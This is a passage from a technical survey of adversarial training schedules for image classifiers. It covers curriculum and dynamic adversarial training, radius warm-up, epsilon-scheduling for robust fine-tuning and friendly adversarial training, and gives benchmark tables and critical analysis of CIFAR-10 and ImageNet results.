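They tested each network with the Carlini and Wagner attack, PGD with 13 step counts from 1 to 100, and black-box attacks. They counted an image as robust only if every attack failed on it. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results as percentages.

| Training | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, 4-bit | DenseNet-161 | DenseNet-161, 4-bit |
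|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 45.39 | 46.27 | 46.18 | 47.04 |
| Curriculum | 41.09 | 62.78 | 41.40 | 61.25 |
| Batch mixing | 38.69 | 39.90 | 33.82 | 35.33 |
| Curriculum and batch mixing | 2.85 | 65.93 | 1.20 | 69.27 |

The full method beats ordinary PGD training by about 20 points, but only because of the rounding. Without rounding, the curriculum does more than four points worse than PGD training. Adding batch mixing, still without rounding, removes nearly all robustness even though the same ResNet-50 kept 73.36% accuracy under attacks of up to seven steps, which is how a network with masked gradients behaves.

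Rounding probably hides the adversarial examples instead of removing them. Its derivative is zero almost everywhere, which Athalye and colleagues list as a cause of masking. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work easily broke quantization when it was the only defence, but they don't describe how their own gradient attacks dealt with the rounding. A fairer test would use an attack that ignores the rounding when computing gradients but applies it when computing predictions.

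A later comparison supports this reading. In *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019) trained WRN-32-10, the wide network of Mądry and colleagues, with a curriculum described only as a gradual increase in the number of steps. The trained network was 46.06% accurate under PGD-20, compared with 45.8% for Mądry and colleagues' own network. Under the Carlini and Wagner attack, it was 42.28% accurate, compared with 46.8% for theirs.

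### Measuring how far the attack has converged

Wang and colleagues also objected to using the number of steps as a measure of strength. Extra steps can overshoot a maximum, and the same number of steps can bring one image close to a maximum and leave another far from it. They proposed measuring convergence directly, with a quantity they call the first-order stationary condition.

Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss at the attacked image $x+\delta$. The condition is the largest rise in the loss that this gradient predicts for any further move inside the box:

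$$c(x+\delta)=\max_{\|\delta'\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\,(\delta'-\delta)^{\top}g.$$

The maximum has a simple formula. Since $\delta$ is fixed, only $\delta'^{\top}g=\sum_i\delta'_i g_i$ can vary. Each term of this sum is largest when $\delta'_i$ lies at the edge that its gradient points to, where it contributes $\varepsilon|g_i|$. Therefore

$$c(x+\delta)=\varepsilon\|g\|_1-\delta^{\top}g=\sum_i |g_i|\,\big(\varepsilon-\delta_i\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\big).$$

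In the last form, each pixel contributes its remaining distance to the harmful edge, multiplied by the size of its gradient. The value is never negative. It is zero when every pixel either is at its harmful edge or has zero gradient, so PGD would not move any pixel further.

We can compute $c$ for the two-pixel classifier from the first section, whose score is $2x_1-x_2$, with the attack starting from (0.50, 0.80) and $\varepsilon=0.1$. If the score is the difference between the two logits, the cross-entropy gradient is $(-2,1)$ times the probability of the wrong class. At the clean image this probability is 0.450, so $c=0.1\times3\times0.450=0.135$. After one step of 0.04, $\delta$ is $(-0.04,0.04)$ and the probability is 0.480, so $c$ falls to $(0.30-0.12)\times0.480=0.086$.

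| Step | Score | Possible further fall in score | Probability of wrong class | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.450 | 0.135 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.480 | 0.086 |
| 2 | −0.04 | 0.06 | 0.510 | 0.031 |
| 3 | −0.10 | 0.00 | 0.525 | 0.000 |

In the same example, when the weights are 1,000 times larger, the gradient at the clean image rounds to zero, so $c$ is zero even though the attack has not moved. A low $c$ therefore shows only that PGD has stalled, which happens both at a good maximum and in a network with masked gradients.

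In an ordinary PGD-trained network, the measure tracks attack strength. Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10, attacked the test images with PGD-10, and sorted the results into 20 groups by their value of $c$, from 0 to 0.1. Accuracy rose roughly linearly with $c$. The loss was harder to interpret because it levelled off at very different values for different images.

### Strong attacks early and late

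Wang and colleagues then followed $c$ through 120 epochs of ordinary PGD training. The attacks converged much better at epoch 10 than at epochs 60 and 100, which they took as a sign that the network was overfitting to strong attacks early on. To test this, they replaced PGD with FGSM for the first 20 epochs and changed nothing else. The final network was more robust. The late attacks also converged better, with more than 35% of the values of $c$ below 0.1, compared with less than 30% when training used PGD throughout.

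The replacement experiment is better evidence than the early values of $c$, which have a simpler explanation. *Amata* (2020) found that the loss changes more steeply with the image as training proceeds, so later attacks need more or smaller steps. Early in training, the loss is less steep and almost any attack converges. *Amata* therefore saves computation by using few steps at first and more later. If this explanation is right, strong attacks early in training waste computation but are not necessarily harmful.

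Wang and colleagues turned their finding into a method called dynamic adversarial training. It sets a threshold for each epoch $t$,

$$c_t=\max\left(c_{\max}-\frac{t\,c_{\max}}{T'},\ 0\right),$$

and stops the attack on an image as soon as $c$ falls to the threshold. On CIFAR-10, $c_{\max}$ was 0.5 and $T'$ was 100 out of 120 epochs, so the threshold was 0.25 at epoch 50 and 0.05 at epoch 90. For the last 20 epochs it was zero, which in practice means that nearly every image receives all ten steps. In the two-pixel example, the attack would stop after the first step at a threshold of 0.10 and after the second at 0.05.

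The table shows, in per cent, how the methods perform under attacks on CIFAR-10. The figures for standard training on the wide network come from Mądry and colleagues (2017).

| Network | Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD-20 | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight layers | Standard | 66.31 | 48.65 | 40.02 | 36.33 |
| Eight layers | Curriculum | 72.40 | 50.47 | 40.12 | 35.77 |
| Eight layers | Dynamic | 72.17 | 52.81 | 42.40 | 37.26 |
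| WRN-32-10 | Standard | 87.3 | 56.1 | 45.8 | 46.8 |
| WRN-32-10 | Curriculum | 77.43 | 57.17 | 46.06 | 42.28 |
| WRN-32-10 | Dynamic | 85.03 | 63.53 | 48.70 | 47.27 |

On the wide network, the gain from dynamic training shrinks as the test attack gets stronger, from 7.4 points under FGSM to 2.9 under PGD-20 and 0.5 under the Carlini and Wagner attack. No AutoAttack result seems to exist for either dynamic or curriculum training, and a half-point advantage over another group's network could easily disappear under it. On the small network, the clearest benefit of both methods was in clean accuracy, which rose by about six points.

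### What the convergence theorem assumes

Wang and colleagues also prove that dynamic training converges. Let $\theta_t$ be the weights after $t$ of $T$ updates, $L_S$ the worst-case training loss, and $\bar c$ an upper limit on $c$ for the images used in training. For a suitable learning rate, they show that

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla L_S(\theta_t)\|_2^2\ \le\ 4\sigma\sqrt{\frac{L\Delta}{T}}+\frac{2L_{\theta x}^2\,\bar c}{\mu}.$$

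The first term shrinks as training gets longer. It depends on the noise in the updates ($\sigma$), the smoothness of the loss ($L$) and how far the initial loss is above its minimum ($\Delta$). The second term is proportional to $\bar c$ and remains however long training lasts. $L_{\theta x}$ bounds how fast the loss gradient with respect to the weights changes with the image, and $\mu$ is the minimum curvature of the loss inside the box.

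The proof needs three assumptions. The gradients must change smoothly with the weights and the image, which is not strictly true of networks with ReLUs, the most common kind of unit. The noise in the updates must have limited variance, a standard assumption. The loss must also be strongly concave in the image throughout every box, so that it curves downwards in all directions and has a single peak. This last assumption conflicts with Mądry and colleagues' restart experiment, which found many separate maxima in the same box.

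Even where the assumptions hold, the theorem doesn't support starting with weak attacks. Its bound is lowest when $\bar c$ is zero from the first update, which describes standard adversarial training with a perfect attack. The bound also concerns only the training loss, so it can't show which schedule makes a network more robust on new images.

### Warming up the radius

The simplest schedule leaves the attack algorithm alone and raises the radius from zero to its final value over the first epochs. Qin and colleagues did this over 15 epochs when they trained with their linearity penalty. Pang and colleagues tested the warm-up by itself on a ResNet-18 with a final radius of 8/255 and 110 epochs of training:

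| Length of radius warm-up | Clean (%) | PGD-10 (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.52 | 53.58 | 48.51 |
| 10 epochs | 82.64 | 53.65 | 48.44 |
| 15 epochs | 82.75 | 53.27 | 48.17 |
| 20 epochs | 82.78 | 53.62 | 48.48 |

None of the three warm-ups improved accuracy under AutoAttack, and clean accuracy rose by a negligible 0.26 points at most. Warming up the learning rate instead, as is common in ordinary training, gave 48.12% to 48.37% accuracy under AutoAttack. Jia and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about schedules in general in 2022, writing that designing attack stages by hand takes much expertise and improves robustness only a little.

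There is nevertheless a theoretical case for warm-up. In *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) studied how the attack radius $\varepsilon$ changes the loss as a function of the weights. One of their examples has a single weight $\theta$, a single input $x=1$ and the loss $\log(1+e^{\theta x})$, so training should make $\theta$ strongly negative. The attacker can move $x$ anywhere between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. The loss is highest at $1-\varepsilon$ when $\theta$ is negative and at $1+\varepsilon$ when $\theta$ is positive. At $\theta=0$, where training might begin, the slope of the worst-case loss therefore jumps from $(1-\varepsilon)/2$ on the negative side to $(1+\varepsilon)/2$ on the positive side.

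| Radius | Slope just below $\theta=0$ | Slope just above $\theta=0$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 1.2 | −0.1 | 1.1 |

At a radius of 0.6, the slope towards the solution is less than half its value on clean data, so training leaves the starting point more slowly. The loss also has a kink, where a tiny change in the weight makes the gradient jump. At a radius of 1.2, the loss rises in both directions, so the best weight is zero and the model gives the same answer for every input.

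Liu and colleagues found the same tendencies in real networks, although the proof for large radii covers only linear models. In the first 2,000 updates on CIFAR-10, a larger radius gave smaller gradients, and the weights moved away from their initial values more slowly. In the last 2,000 updates, a larger radius gave larger gradients, which suggests that the weights were still oscillating instead of settling. Training can also fail completely when all the units in one layer output zero for every image, because no gradient passes through that layer. In practice, this happens mostly when a narrow network is trained with a large radius.

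As expected, gradually strengthening the attack helped with the slow start on MNIST with a radius of 0.4. The networks trained well over a wider range of learning rates, and the narrowest networks learned the task only with this warm-up. Warming up the learning rate instead was less reliable, and training sometimes failed to converge.

The benefit was smaller on CIFAR-10. The table converts Liu and colleagues' error rates for a ResNet-18 into accuracies, in per cent. The linear schedule increased the radius at a rate that would have reached 16/255 by the end of training, but capped it at 8/255, which it reached halfway through. In the periodic version, the schedules for the radius and the learning rate restarted after epochs 100 and 150, and predictions came from an ensemble of three networks, one saved at the end of each period.

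| Radius | Clean | PGD-100 | AutoAttack's PGD, cross-entropy | AutoAttack's PGD, rescaling-proof loss | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 81.38 | 45.03 | 42.74 | 43.40 | 49.41 |
| Linear | 81.45 | 46.59 | 44.31 | 44.55 | 50.34 |
| Constant, three networks | 79.00 | 51.13 | 49.71 | 49.02 | 53.16 |
| Linear, three networks | 79.74 | 51.48 | 50.27 | 49.32 | 53.53 |

For a single network, the radius schedule raised accuracy by 1.15 points under the attack whose loss is unaffected by rescaling, several times the spread of about 0.25 points between runs. With three networks combined, the schedule's gain fell to 0.30 points. Combining three networks raised accuracy by more than five points even at a constant radius.

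Overfitting may explain why Liu and colleagues saw a gain for single networks while Pang and colleagues saw none. Liu's group tested the last checkpoint after 200 epochs, by which time adversarially trained networks have usually lost robustness, and Pang's group tested the best checkpoint. Raising the radius slowly leaves fewer epochs at the full radius, so the last checkpoint may be less overfitted even if the best one is no better. This is a guess, but it fits Liu's low baseline of 43.40% at a constant radius, compared with Pang's 48.51%.

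Warm-up has worked better with vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. Unlike convolutional networks, they have little built-in bias towards treating neighbouring pixels as related. Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, noticed that a small transformer improved little in the first epochs of adversarial training. They trained it on 100 classes of ImageNet with a radius of 4/255 and tested it with AutoAttack's cross-entropy PGD. A 20-epoch warm-up raised accuracy under attack from 30.48% to 34.88% and clean accuracy from 48.46% to 56.10%.

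The gain from warm-up almost vanished when Debenedetti and colleagues moved to the full ImageNet with a larger transformer. Ten epochs of warm-up raised AutoAttack accuracy by only 0.66 points, from 28.70% to 29.36%. Lighter data augmentation (random alteration of the training images) added 9.42 points, and stronger weight decay added 3.00. The researchers suggest that warm-up helps transformers because transformers have few built-in assumptions about images. The size of the dataset probably matters too, since an epoch on the full ImageNet contains ten times as many images and a slow start takes up a smaller share of training.

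### Fine-tuning a network that is not robust

Most users of large networks download one already trained on a large dataset and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset of their own. Nearly all the downloadable networks had ordinary, non-robust training. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when users fine-tune these networks with adversarial training.

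The experiments used six pretrained networks and five datasets: aircraft models, car models, bird species, dog breeds, and the everyday objects of Caltech-256. Even a fixed radius of 1/255 lowered clean accuracy by up to 14 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. A fixed radius of 4/255 lowered it by at least ten points and left some networks with less than 5%.

In ordinary fine-tuning, validation accuracy rises from the first epoch. In 50 epochs of adversarial training at a radius of 4/255, it stayed close to chance until about epoch 10 on Caltech, epoch 25 on the cars and past epoch 30 on the aircraft. Ngnawé and colleagues measured this delay as the number of epochs before clean validation accuracy passed 5%. The delay grew with the radius, and its correlation with the final loss of accuracy was above 0.9. The correlation can't show that the delay caused the loss, but a network that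 begins to learn at epoch 30 has only 20 epochs left.

Their remedy, epsilon-scheduling, multiplies the final radius by a factor $\alpha(t)$ that has two breakpoints:

$$\alpha(t)=\begin{cases}0 & t<T_1,\\[2pt] \dfrac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1} & T_1\le t<T_2,\\[6pt] 1 & t\ge T_2.\end{cases}$$

They set $T_1$ to 12 and $T_2$ to 37. With a final radius of 8/255, the network trains on clean images for 12 epochs, and the radius then grows to 1.6/255 at epoch 17 and 8/255 at epoch 37. They based both values on the worst case, a Swin transformer on the aircraft images. It reached 90% of its final accuracy at epoch 11 in ordinary fine-tuning, and the average delay with a fixed radius was about 37 epochs. They used the same values everywhere else.

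The table gives the results for the Swin transformer in per cent. The attack is a ten-step version of AutoAttack's cross-entropy PGD, with the same radius as in training.

| Dataset | Radius | Clean, fixed | Clean, schedule | Attacked, fixed | Attacked, schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 4/255 | 7.70 | 73.80 | 4.80 | 32.00 |
| Cars | 4/255 | 60.20 | 84.70 | 29.70 | 43.20 |
| Birds | 4/255 | 72.25 | 82.29 | 41.87 | 41.61 |
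| Dogs | 4/255 | 61.89 | 72.70 | 26.89 | 24.32 |
| Caltech | 4/255 | 79.97 | 85.43 | 57.16 | 56.39 |
| Aircraft | 8/255 | 4.20 | 69.20 | 2.70 | 22.40 |
| Cars | 8/255 | 13.20 | 78.00 | 5.60 | 23.50 |
| Birds | 8/255 | 45.89 | 74.80 | 13.60 | 21.07 |
| Dogs | 8/255 | 46.05 | 60.49 | 11.08 | 8.73 |
| Caltech | 8/255 | 68.87 | 80.27 | 38.10 | 38.67 |

(For cars at 8/255 with a fixed radius, another table in the same paper gives 6.50% clean and 3.2% under attack.)

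The schedule raised clean accuracy in every case, by 5 to 66 points. It greatly improved accuracy under attack where training at a fixed radius had nearly failed, but changed it little or lowered it slightly where fixed-radius training had worked. Across all six networks, it improved accuracy under attack in 21 of 30 combinations at 4/255. At 8/255, it did so in 27 of 30 according to the paper's table, or 28 according to its text.

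The large gains hold under AutoAttack, which Ngnawé and colleagues ran on the Swin transformer for two datasets. At 8/255, the schedule raised accuracy from 0.80% to 21.50% on the aircraft dataset and from 2.40% to 22.90% on the cars dataset. They had tuned the learning rate and weight decay for the fixed radius and reused those values for the schedule, so better tuning can't explain the difference.

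They prefer to score networks by expected robustness, which is the average accuracy over all radii from zero to the training radius. The schedule improved this score in all 60 combinations. However, the average includes clean accuracy, so it can rise while robustness at the full radius falls. For the Swin transformer on dogs at 4/255, the schedule raised expected robustness from 44.17% to 48.50% but lowered accuracy at the full radius by 2.57 points.

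The two breakpoints matter more than a default setting would suggest. These are results for the Swin transformer on cars at 8/255, with the same ten-step attack:

| $T_1$ | $T_2$ | Clean (%) | Attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 36.20 | 10.50 |
| 0 | 50 | 75.40 | 19.90 |
| 5 | 25 | 74.80 | 26.00 |
| 12 | 12 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| 12 | 30 | 78.10 | 26.60 |
| 12 | 37 | 78.00 | 23.50 |
| 25 | 50 | 81.00 | 12.10 |

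Jumping from clean images to the full radius at epoch 12 ruined the network, even though it had already learned the task. A later or slower rise favours clean accuracy and leaves too little training time at the full radius. The default of 12 and 37 is about three points less robust than the best setting in the table.

### Why the starting point matters

A network that starts from random weights has no learned features to lose. If it learns little in the first epochs at full radius, it can catch up later, and Pang and colleagues' run still had most of its 110 epochs left after the longest warm-up. A pretrained network starts with features that already distinguish wheels, wings and feathers, but these features are not robust, so a strong attack makes them useless for the new task and produces a high loss. Training then changes them before the new output layer has learned to use them, and a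 small dataset may not contain enough images to rebuild them.

Several of Ngnawé and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When they drew a random radius between zero and 4/255 for each epoch, the average radius was half as large, but the Swin transformer reached 7.90% under attack on the aircraft, compared with 32.00% for the schedule. Weak attacks therefore have to come first, not just be mixed in throughout training. The architecture can't be the main reason either, because a ResNet-50, the kind of network for which warm-up had seemed useless, went from 2.90% to 19.30% under attack on the cars at 4/255.

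A schedule can help even without pretraining. The narrow MNIST networks and the small vision transformer started from random weights, but a fixed radius gave them a bad start too. Ngnawé and colleagues point out that when Ding and colleagues raised the radius linearly in training from scratch, it helped only at 24/255, where ordinary PGD training had left their network at chance. A ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 learns without a schedule. Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern with their eight-layer network, where the gain from weak early attacks shrank as they lowered the radius from 8/255 to 2/255.

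If this explanation is right, a schedule should be unnecessary when the pretrained features are already robust, because a strong attack damages them less. Ngnawé and colleagues repeated their experiments with networks adversarially pretrained on ImageNet. On the aircraft images at 4/255, a robust Swin transformer reached 56.50% accuracy under attack when fine-tuned with a fixed radius and 49.90% with the schedule. The schedule's initial clean epochs had apparently removed some of the network's original robustness.

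## Stopping the attack once it succeeds: friendly adversarial training

A radius schedule sets the same limit for every image in an epoch, and the designer must choose its breakpoints by hand. In *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) instead let the network's predictions set the strength of the attack. (This is not the Zhang who led the work on TRADES.) Their method, friendly adversarial training, runs PGD on each image but stops when the network misclassifies it, or soon after. They claim that this makes networks robust without lowering clean accuracy.

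### Why a full-strength attack might be too strong

If an image lies near the decision boundary, PGD-10 may cause an error in two steps and use the other eight to push the image further into the wrong class. Zhang and colleagues call the result cross-over mixture. For example, attacked images of birds end up among those of deer and vice versa, and the network has to learn to tell them apart. They argue that in bad cases this "kills" the training.

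To show the effect, they trained an eight-layer network on clean CIFAR-10 images of birds and deer and plotted the output of its seventh layer in two dimensions. The clean images formed two separate groups. PGD-20 mixed the groups thoroughly, while an attack that stopped at the first misclassification left them mostly apart.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because a network trained on clean images has almost no resistance, so a full attack can easily make a bird's internal features resemble a deer's. Adversarial training exists to remove this weakness, and the plots don't show how much mixing remains once a network is partly robust. The mixing also happens in the network's features and not necessarily in the images, whereas Addepalli and colleagues were worried about attacks that make a frog look like a deer to a person.

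### The least harmful mistake

Standard adversarial training looks for the permitted image with the highest loss. Friendly training looks for the one with the lowest loss among those that the network gets wrong by at least some margin $\rho$:

$$\tilde x_i=\arg\min_{\|\tilde x-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(f_\theta(\tilde x),y_i)\quad\text{such that}\quad L(f_\theta(\tilde x),y_i)-\min_{y}L(f_\theta(\tilde x),y)\ \ge\ \rho.$$

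With cross-entropy, the left side of the constraint is the highest class log-probability minus the log-probability of the true class. This equals the difference between the two classes' logits, which is the margin loss when the image is misclassified. If the network classifies every permitted image correctly, none satisfies the constraint, and the method trains on the image with the highest loss, as usual.

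Suppose there are two classes and $\rho=0.5$. The model then gives the true class a probability of 38% on the friendly example, for a loss of 0.97. A full attack on the same image might lower that probability to 5%, for a loss of 3.00. The two examples differ less in their effect on training than in their loss, because the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the true-class logit has size one minus the true-class probability. The gradient's size is 0.62 for the friendly example and 0.95 for the other. Much of the method's effect must therefore come from where the training image lies.

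### PGD-K-τ, line by line

Zhang and colleagues approximate this objective with an algorithm called PGD-K-τ, where $K$ is the maximum number of steps and $\tau$ the number of extra steps after the first error:

1. Start from the clean image.
2. If the network misclassifies the current image and $\tau$ is zero, stop.
3. If the network misclassifies it and $\tau$ is above zero, subtract one from $\tau$.
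4. Take an ordinary PGD step, clip the result to the box, and subtract one from $K$.
5. Return to line 2 unless $K$ has reached zero.

Setting $\tau=K$ gives ordinary PGD-K starting from the clean image. With $\tau=0$, the network trains on the clean version of any image it already gets wrong.

Input A from the section on training radii shows the difference between $\tau=0$ and $\tau=2$. The classifier's score is $2x_1-x_2$, and a negative score is an error. A has a score of 0.09. The radius is 0.10, the step size is 0.02, and $K$ is 10.

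| Steps taken | Image | Score | With τ = 0 | With τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.40, 0.71) | 0.09 | step | step |
| 1 | (0.38, 0.73) | 0.03 | step | step |
| 2 | (0.36, 0.75) | −0.03 | stop | τ falls to 1, step |
| 3 | (0.34, 0.77) | −0.09 | – | τ falls to 0, step |
| 4 | (0.32, 0.79) | −0.15 | – | stop |

Ordinary PGD-10 would reach the corner (0.30, 0.81) at the fifth step, with a score of −0.21, and stay there. Input B, which starts with a score of 0.21, also ends at −0.03 when $\tau=0$, but needs four steps. No attack at this radius can flip the prediction for input C, so C receives all ten steps and the model trains on the full-strength attack.

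MMA training would use nearly the same images for A and B, but it has to search for the boundary, whereas PGD-K-τ only checks a prediction it computes anyway.

Zhang and colleagues treat $\tau\alpha$ as an approximation to $\rho$. The approximation is loose because $\tau\alpha$ is a distance in pixel values and $\rho$ is a difference in loss. Two extra steps may barely change one image's loss but greatly raise another's.

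### What the upper bound justifies

The theoretical case for the method is an upper bound on the adversarial risk $R_{\text{rob}}$, the share of inputs for which some permitted change causes an error. For any loss that is never negative and is at least 1 on every error, Zhang and colleagues prove that

$$R_{\text{rob}}(f)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\,L(f(X),Y)+\mathbb{E}\,\ell^*(f(X'),Y),$$

$$\ell^*=\begin{cases}\min L(f(X'),Y)+\rho & \text{if } f(X')\ne Y,\\ \max L(f(X'),Y) & \text{if } f(X')=Y.\end{cases}$$

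The proof splits the risk into errors on clean images and errors that only an attack causes, and bounds each part by one of the two terms. The second term alone is enough to bound the whole risk. If a permitted change causes an error, the image adds 1 to the risk, and $\ell^*$ is at least 1. Otherwise the image adds nothing, and $\ell^*$ is at least zero. This matters because the basic version of friendly training has no separate loss on clean images.

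The bound is tighter than one that uses the highest loss. Dividing cross-entropy by $\log 2$ makes it at least 1 on every error. With this scaling, input A contributes about 1.02 with the friendly example and 1.16 with the full attack, while its true contribution to the risk is 1.

But a tighter bound isn't necessarily a better training objective. The tightest possible bound is the risk itself, which is useless for training because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The theorem compares two quantities for the same network, so it can't show which one produces a more robust network after 100 epochs of training. It also assumes that the search finds an error whenever one exists. PGD doesn't guarantee this, although standard adversarial training has the same problem.

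A better argument for the method is that its attacks get stronger as the network improves. Once the network classifies A's friendly example correctly, the next attack on A has to go further. If the network learns to defend the whole box, the attack eventually runs at full strength. For images the network never learns to defend, the attack keeps stopping early, which probably helps clean accuracy but may reduce robustness.

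### The effect of τ, and the saving in computation

Zhang and colleagues trained a small network and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with every value of $\tau$ from 0 to 10, five times each. Clean accuracy fell as $\tau$ grew. Accuracy under both PGD and the Carlini and Wagner attack rose at first but levelled off above about $\tau=2$. They therefore recommend values from 0 to 3.

The step size of 0.007 explains some of this plateau. Five steps are enough to move a pixel from its clean value to the edge of the box. If the model misclassifies an image after two steps, $\tau=3$ already lets the attack reach the edge, and a higher value adds little.

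The method also used fewer backward passes than the ten per image that PGD-10 needs. The number rose during training as the network became harder to fool, with a small jump each time the learning rate fell. By Bartoldson and colleagues' way of counting, an average of five attack steps would reduce the compute for an update from 23 forward passes to 13. To get the full reduction, the training code has to remove finished images from the batch while the attack continues on the others.

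Zhang and colleagues present the rising step count as an advantage over earlier curricula, whose designers must decide when to strengthen the attack. But they still made part of this choice by hand for their main results, starting with $\tau=0$ and raising it by one at epoch 50 and again at epoch 90.

### Training at large radii

If full-strength attacks mix the classes, the harm should grow with the radius. Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 at radii from 0.03 to 0.15 (about 8/255 to 38/255) and tested them mainly at 8/255. Accuracy under PGD first rose slightly with the training radius, but standard adversarial training basically failed above about 0.06 (15/255). Friendly training kept working at larger radii, although with $\tau=3$ it also began to decline above 0.09.

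The perturbation size at which ordinary PGD training fails seems to depend on the other training settings, because Ding and colleagues and Addepalli and colleagues both used it successfully at 16/255. On SVHN, Zhang and colleagues saw standard adversarial training fail above 0.03, or about 8/255, but *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020), a follow-up from much of the same group, puts the limit on that dataset at 16/255.

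A second problem is that friendly training did badly under the Carlini and Wagner attack when the training radius exceeded 0.075. As the radius grew, accuracy rose under PGD but fell under this attack. Zhang and colleagues explain that the two attacks follow different gradients, so a network trained against one may not resist the other. But their version of the Carlini and Wagner attack is PGD with a different loss, and it searches the same box. A network that had become more robust inside that box should resist both attacks, so some of the gain under PGD was probably specific to PGD.

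### Results on wide networks

The main comparison uses WRN-32-10 on CIFAR-10, and all tests use a radius of 0.031. The figures for friendly training are percentages, each the median of five runs at the last checkpoint. Zhang and colleagues copied the standard and dynamic results from Wang and colleagues' 2019 paper.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD-20 | Carlini and Wagner | PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
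| Standard | 87.30 | 56.10 | 45.80 | 46.80 | – |
| Dynamic | 85.03 | 63.53 | 48.70 | 47.27 | – |
| Friendly, 8/255 | 89.34 | 65.52 | 46.13 | 46.82 | 45.31 |
| Friendly, 16/255 | 87.00 | 65.94 | 49.86 | 48.65 | 49.56 |

At 8/255, friendly training gained two points of clean accuracy and matched standard training under PGD-20. At 16/255, it matched standard training on clean images and gained four points under PGD-20. These results are the evidence for the claim that robustness need not reduce clean accuracy.

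The friendly versions of TRADES and MART had already shown some loss of robustness alongside higher clean accuracy. On WRN-34-10 with a radius of 8/255, the friendly version of TRADES raised clean accuracy by 1.68 points and lowered accuracy under PGD-20 by 0.63 points. For MART, clean accuracy rose by 2.78 points and PGD-20 accuracy fell by only 0.35, but accuracy under the Carlini and Wagner attack fell by 1.39.

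### Stronger tests

*Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* mainly proposes weighting images by how many steps the attack needs, but it also retests friendly training against a standard baseline trained for the paper. The strongest attack in this comparison, PGD+, runs 40 steps of size 0.01 from each of five random starts, 200 steps in all. The networks are again WRN-32-10s, and each method is run five times. "Best" means the checkpoint with the highest PGD-20 accuracy between epochs 59 and 100.

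| Checkpoint | Training | Clean (%) | PGD-20 (%) | PGD+ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Standard | 86.92 | 51.96 | 51.28 |
| Best | Friendly | 89.16 | 51.24 | 46.14 |
| Last | Standard | 86.62 | 46.73 | 46.08 |
| Last | Friendly | 88.18 | 46.79 | 45.80 |

The original result holds at the last checkpoint, where friendly training is 1.56 points better on clean images and only 0.28 points worse under PGD+. But by then the standard network has overfitted and lost five points of robustness. At the best checkpoints, friendly training is 2.24 points better on clean images and 5.14 points worse under PGD+.

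PGD-20 detected almost none of this loss. Going from PGD-20 to PGD+ lowered the standard network's accuracy by 0.68 points and the friendly network's by 5.10. The follow-up paper also reports that single PGD attacks of up to 100 steps had converged, so the extra starts or the larger steps probably caused the friendly network's larger drop. Choosing the checkpoint by PGD-20 accuracy must have made the problem worse, since it favours networks that happen to resist that attack.

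Pang and colleagues tested the method with AutoAttack. They tried three schedules for $\tau$ and kept the rest of their training recipe fixed. Each schedule is named here by the two epochs at which $\tau$ rises by one. All figures are percentages.

| Network | Training | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Standard | 82.52 | 53.58 | 48.51 |
| ResNet-18 | Friendly, 40 and 70 | 86.52 | 52.65 | 46.60 |
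| ResNet-18 | Friendly, 40 and 100 | 86.56 | 53.22 | 46.04 |
| ResNet-18 | Friendly, 60 and 100 | 85.67 | 52.90 | 45.96 |
| WRN-34-10 | Standard | 86.07 | 56.60 | 52.19 |
| WRN-34-10 | Friendly, 40 and 70 | 88.29 | 56.06 | 50.19 |
| WRN-34-10 | Friendly, 40 and 100 | 88.25 | 55.49 | 49.44 |
| WRN-34-10 | Friendly, 60 and 100 | 88.81 | 56.41 | 49.81 |

Friendly training raised the ResNet-18's clean accuracy by three to four points and lowered its PGD-10 accuracy by less than one. Accuracy under AutoAttack fell by 1.9 to 2.6 points on the ResNet-18 and by 2.0 to 2.8 on the larger network, so testing with PGD-10 alone would have made friendly training look better than it was. Pang and colleagues concluded that stopping the attack early may reduce worst-case robustness.

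### A fair trade or a hidden loss

These results may mean that friendly training simply picks a different balance between clean and robust accuracy. The schedules fit this reading, since on both networks the one that raised $\tau$ earliest lost the least under AutoAttack. A WRN-34-10 that Zhang and colleagues released also fits, because it is about as robust as the original TRADES network but has no advantage on clean images. Pang and colleagues quote leaderboard figures of 53.51% under AutoAttack and 84.52% on clean images for this network, compared with 53.08% and 84.92% for the TRADES network.

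The other reading is that friendly training makes networks look more robust than they are. The best evidence is the five-point drop under PGD+ and the falling accuracy under the Carlini and Wagner attack at large radii. Gradient masking could be the cause. A simpler possibility is that the network learns to classify many attacked images correctly by only a small margin, because friendly examples lie just across the boundary. A slightly better attack would then make the network misclassify many of those images.

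Both readings are probably right. Friendly training gives up some robustness for clean accuracy, and evaluations with weak attacks miss most of the loss. Some users may still want this trade. With the best schedule on the ResNet-18, friendly training loses about two points of AutoAttack accuracy and gains four points of clean accuracy. The obvious alternative, standard training at a slightly smaller radius, also favours clean accuracy, but neither group included it in these comparisons, so it's hard to say which method offers the better trade-off.

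### Stopping at a limit that rises

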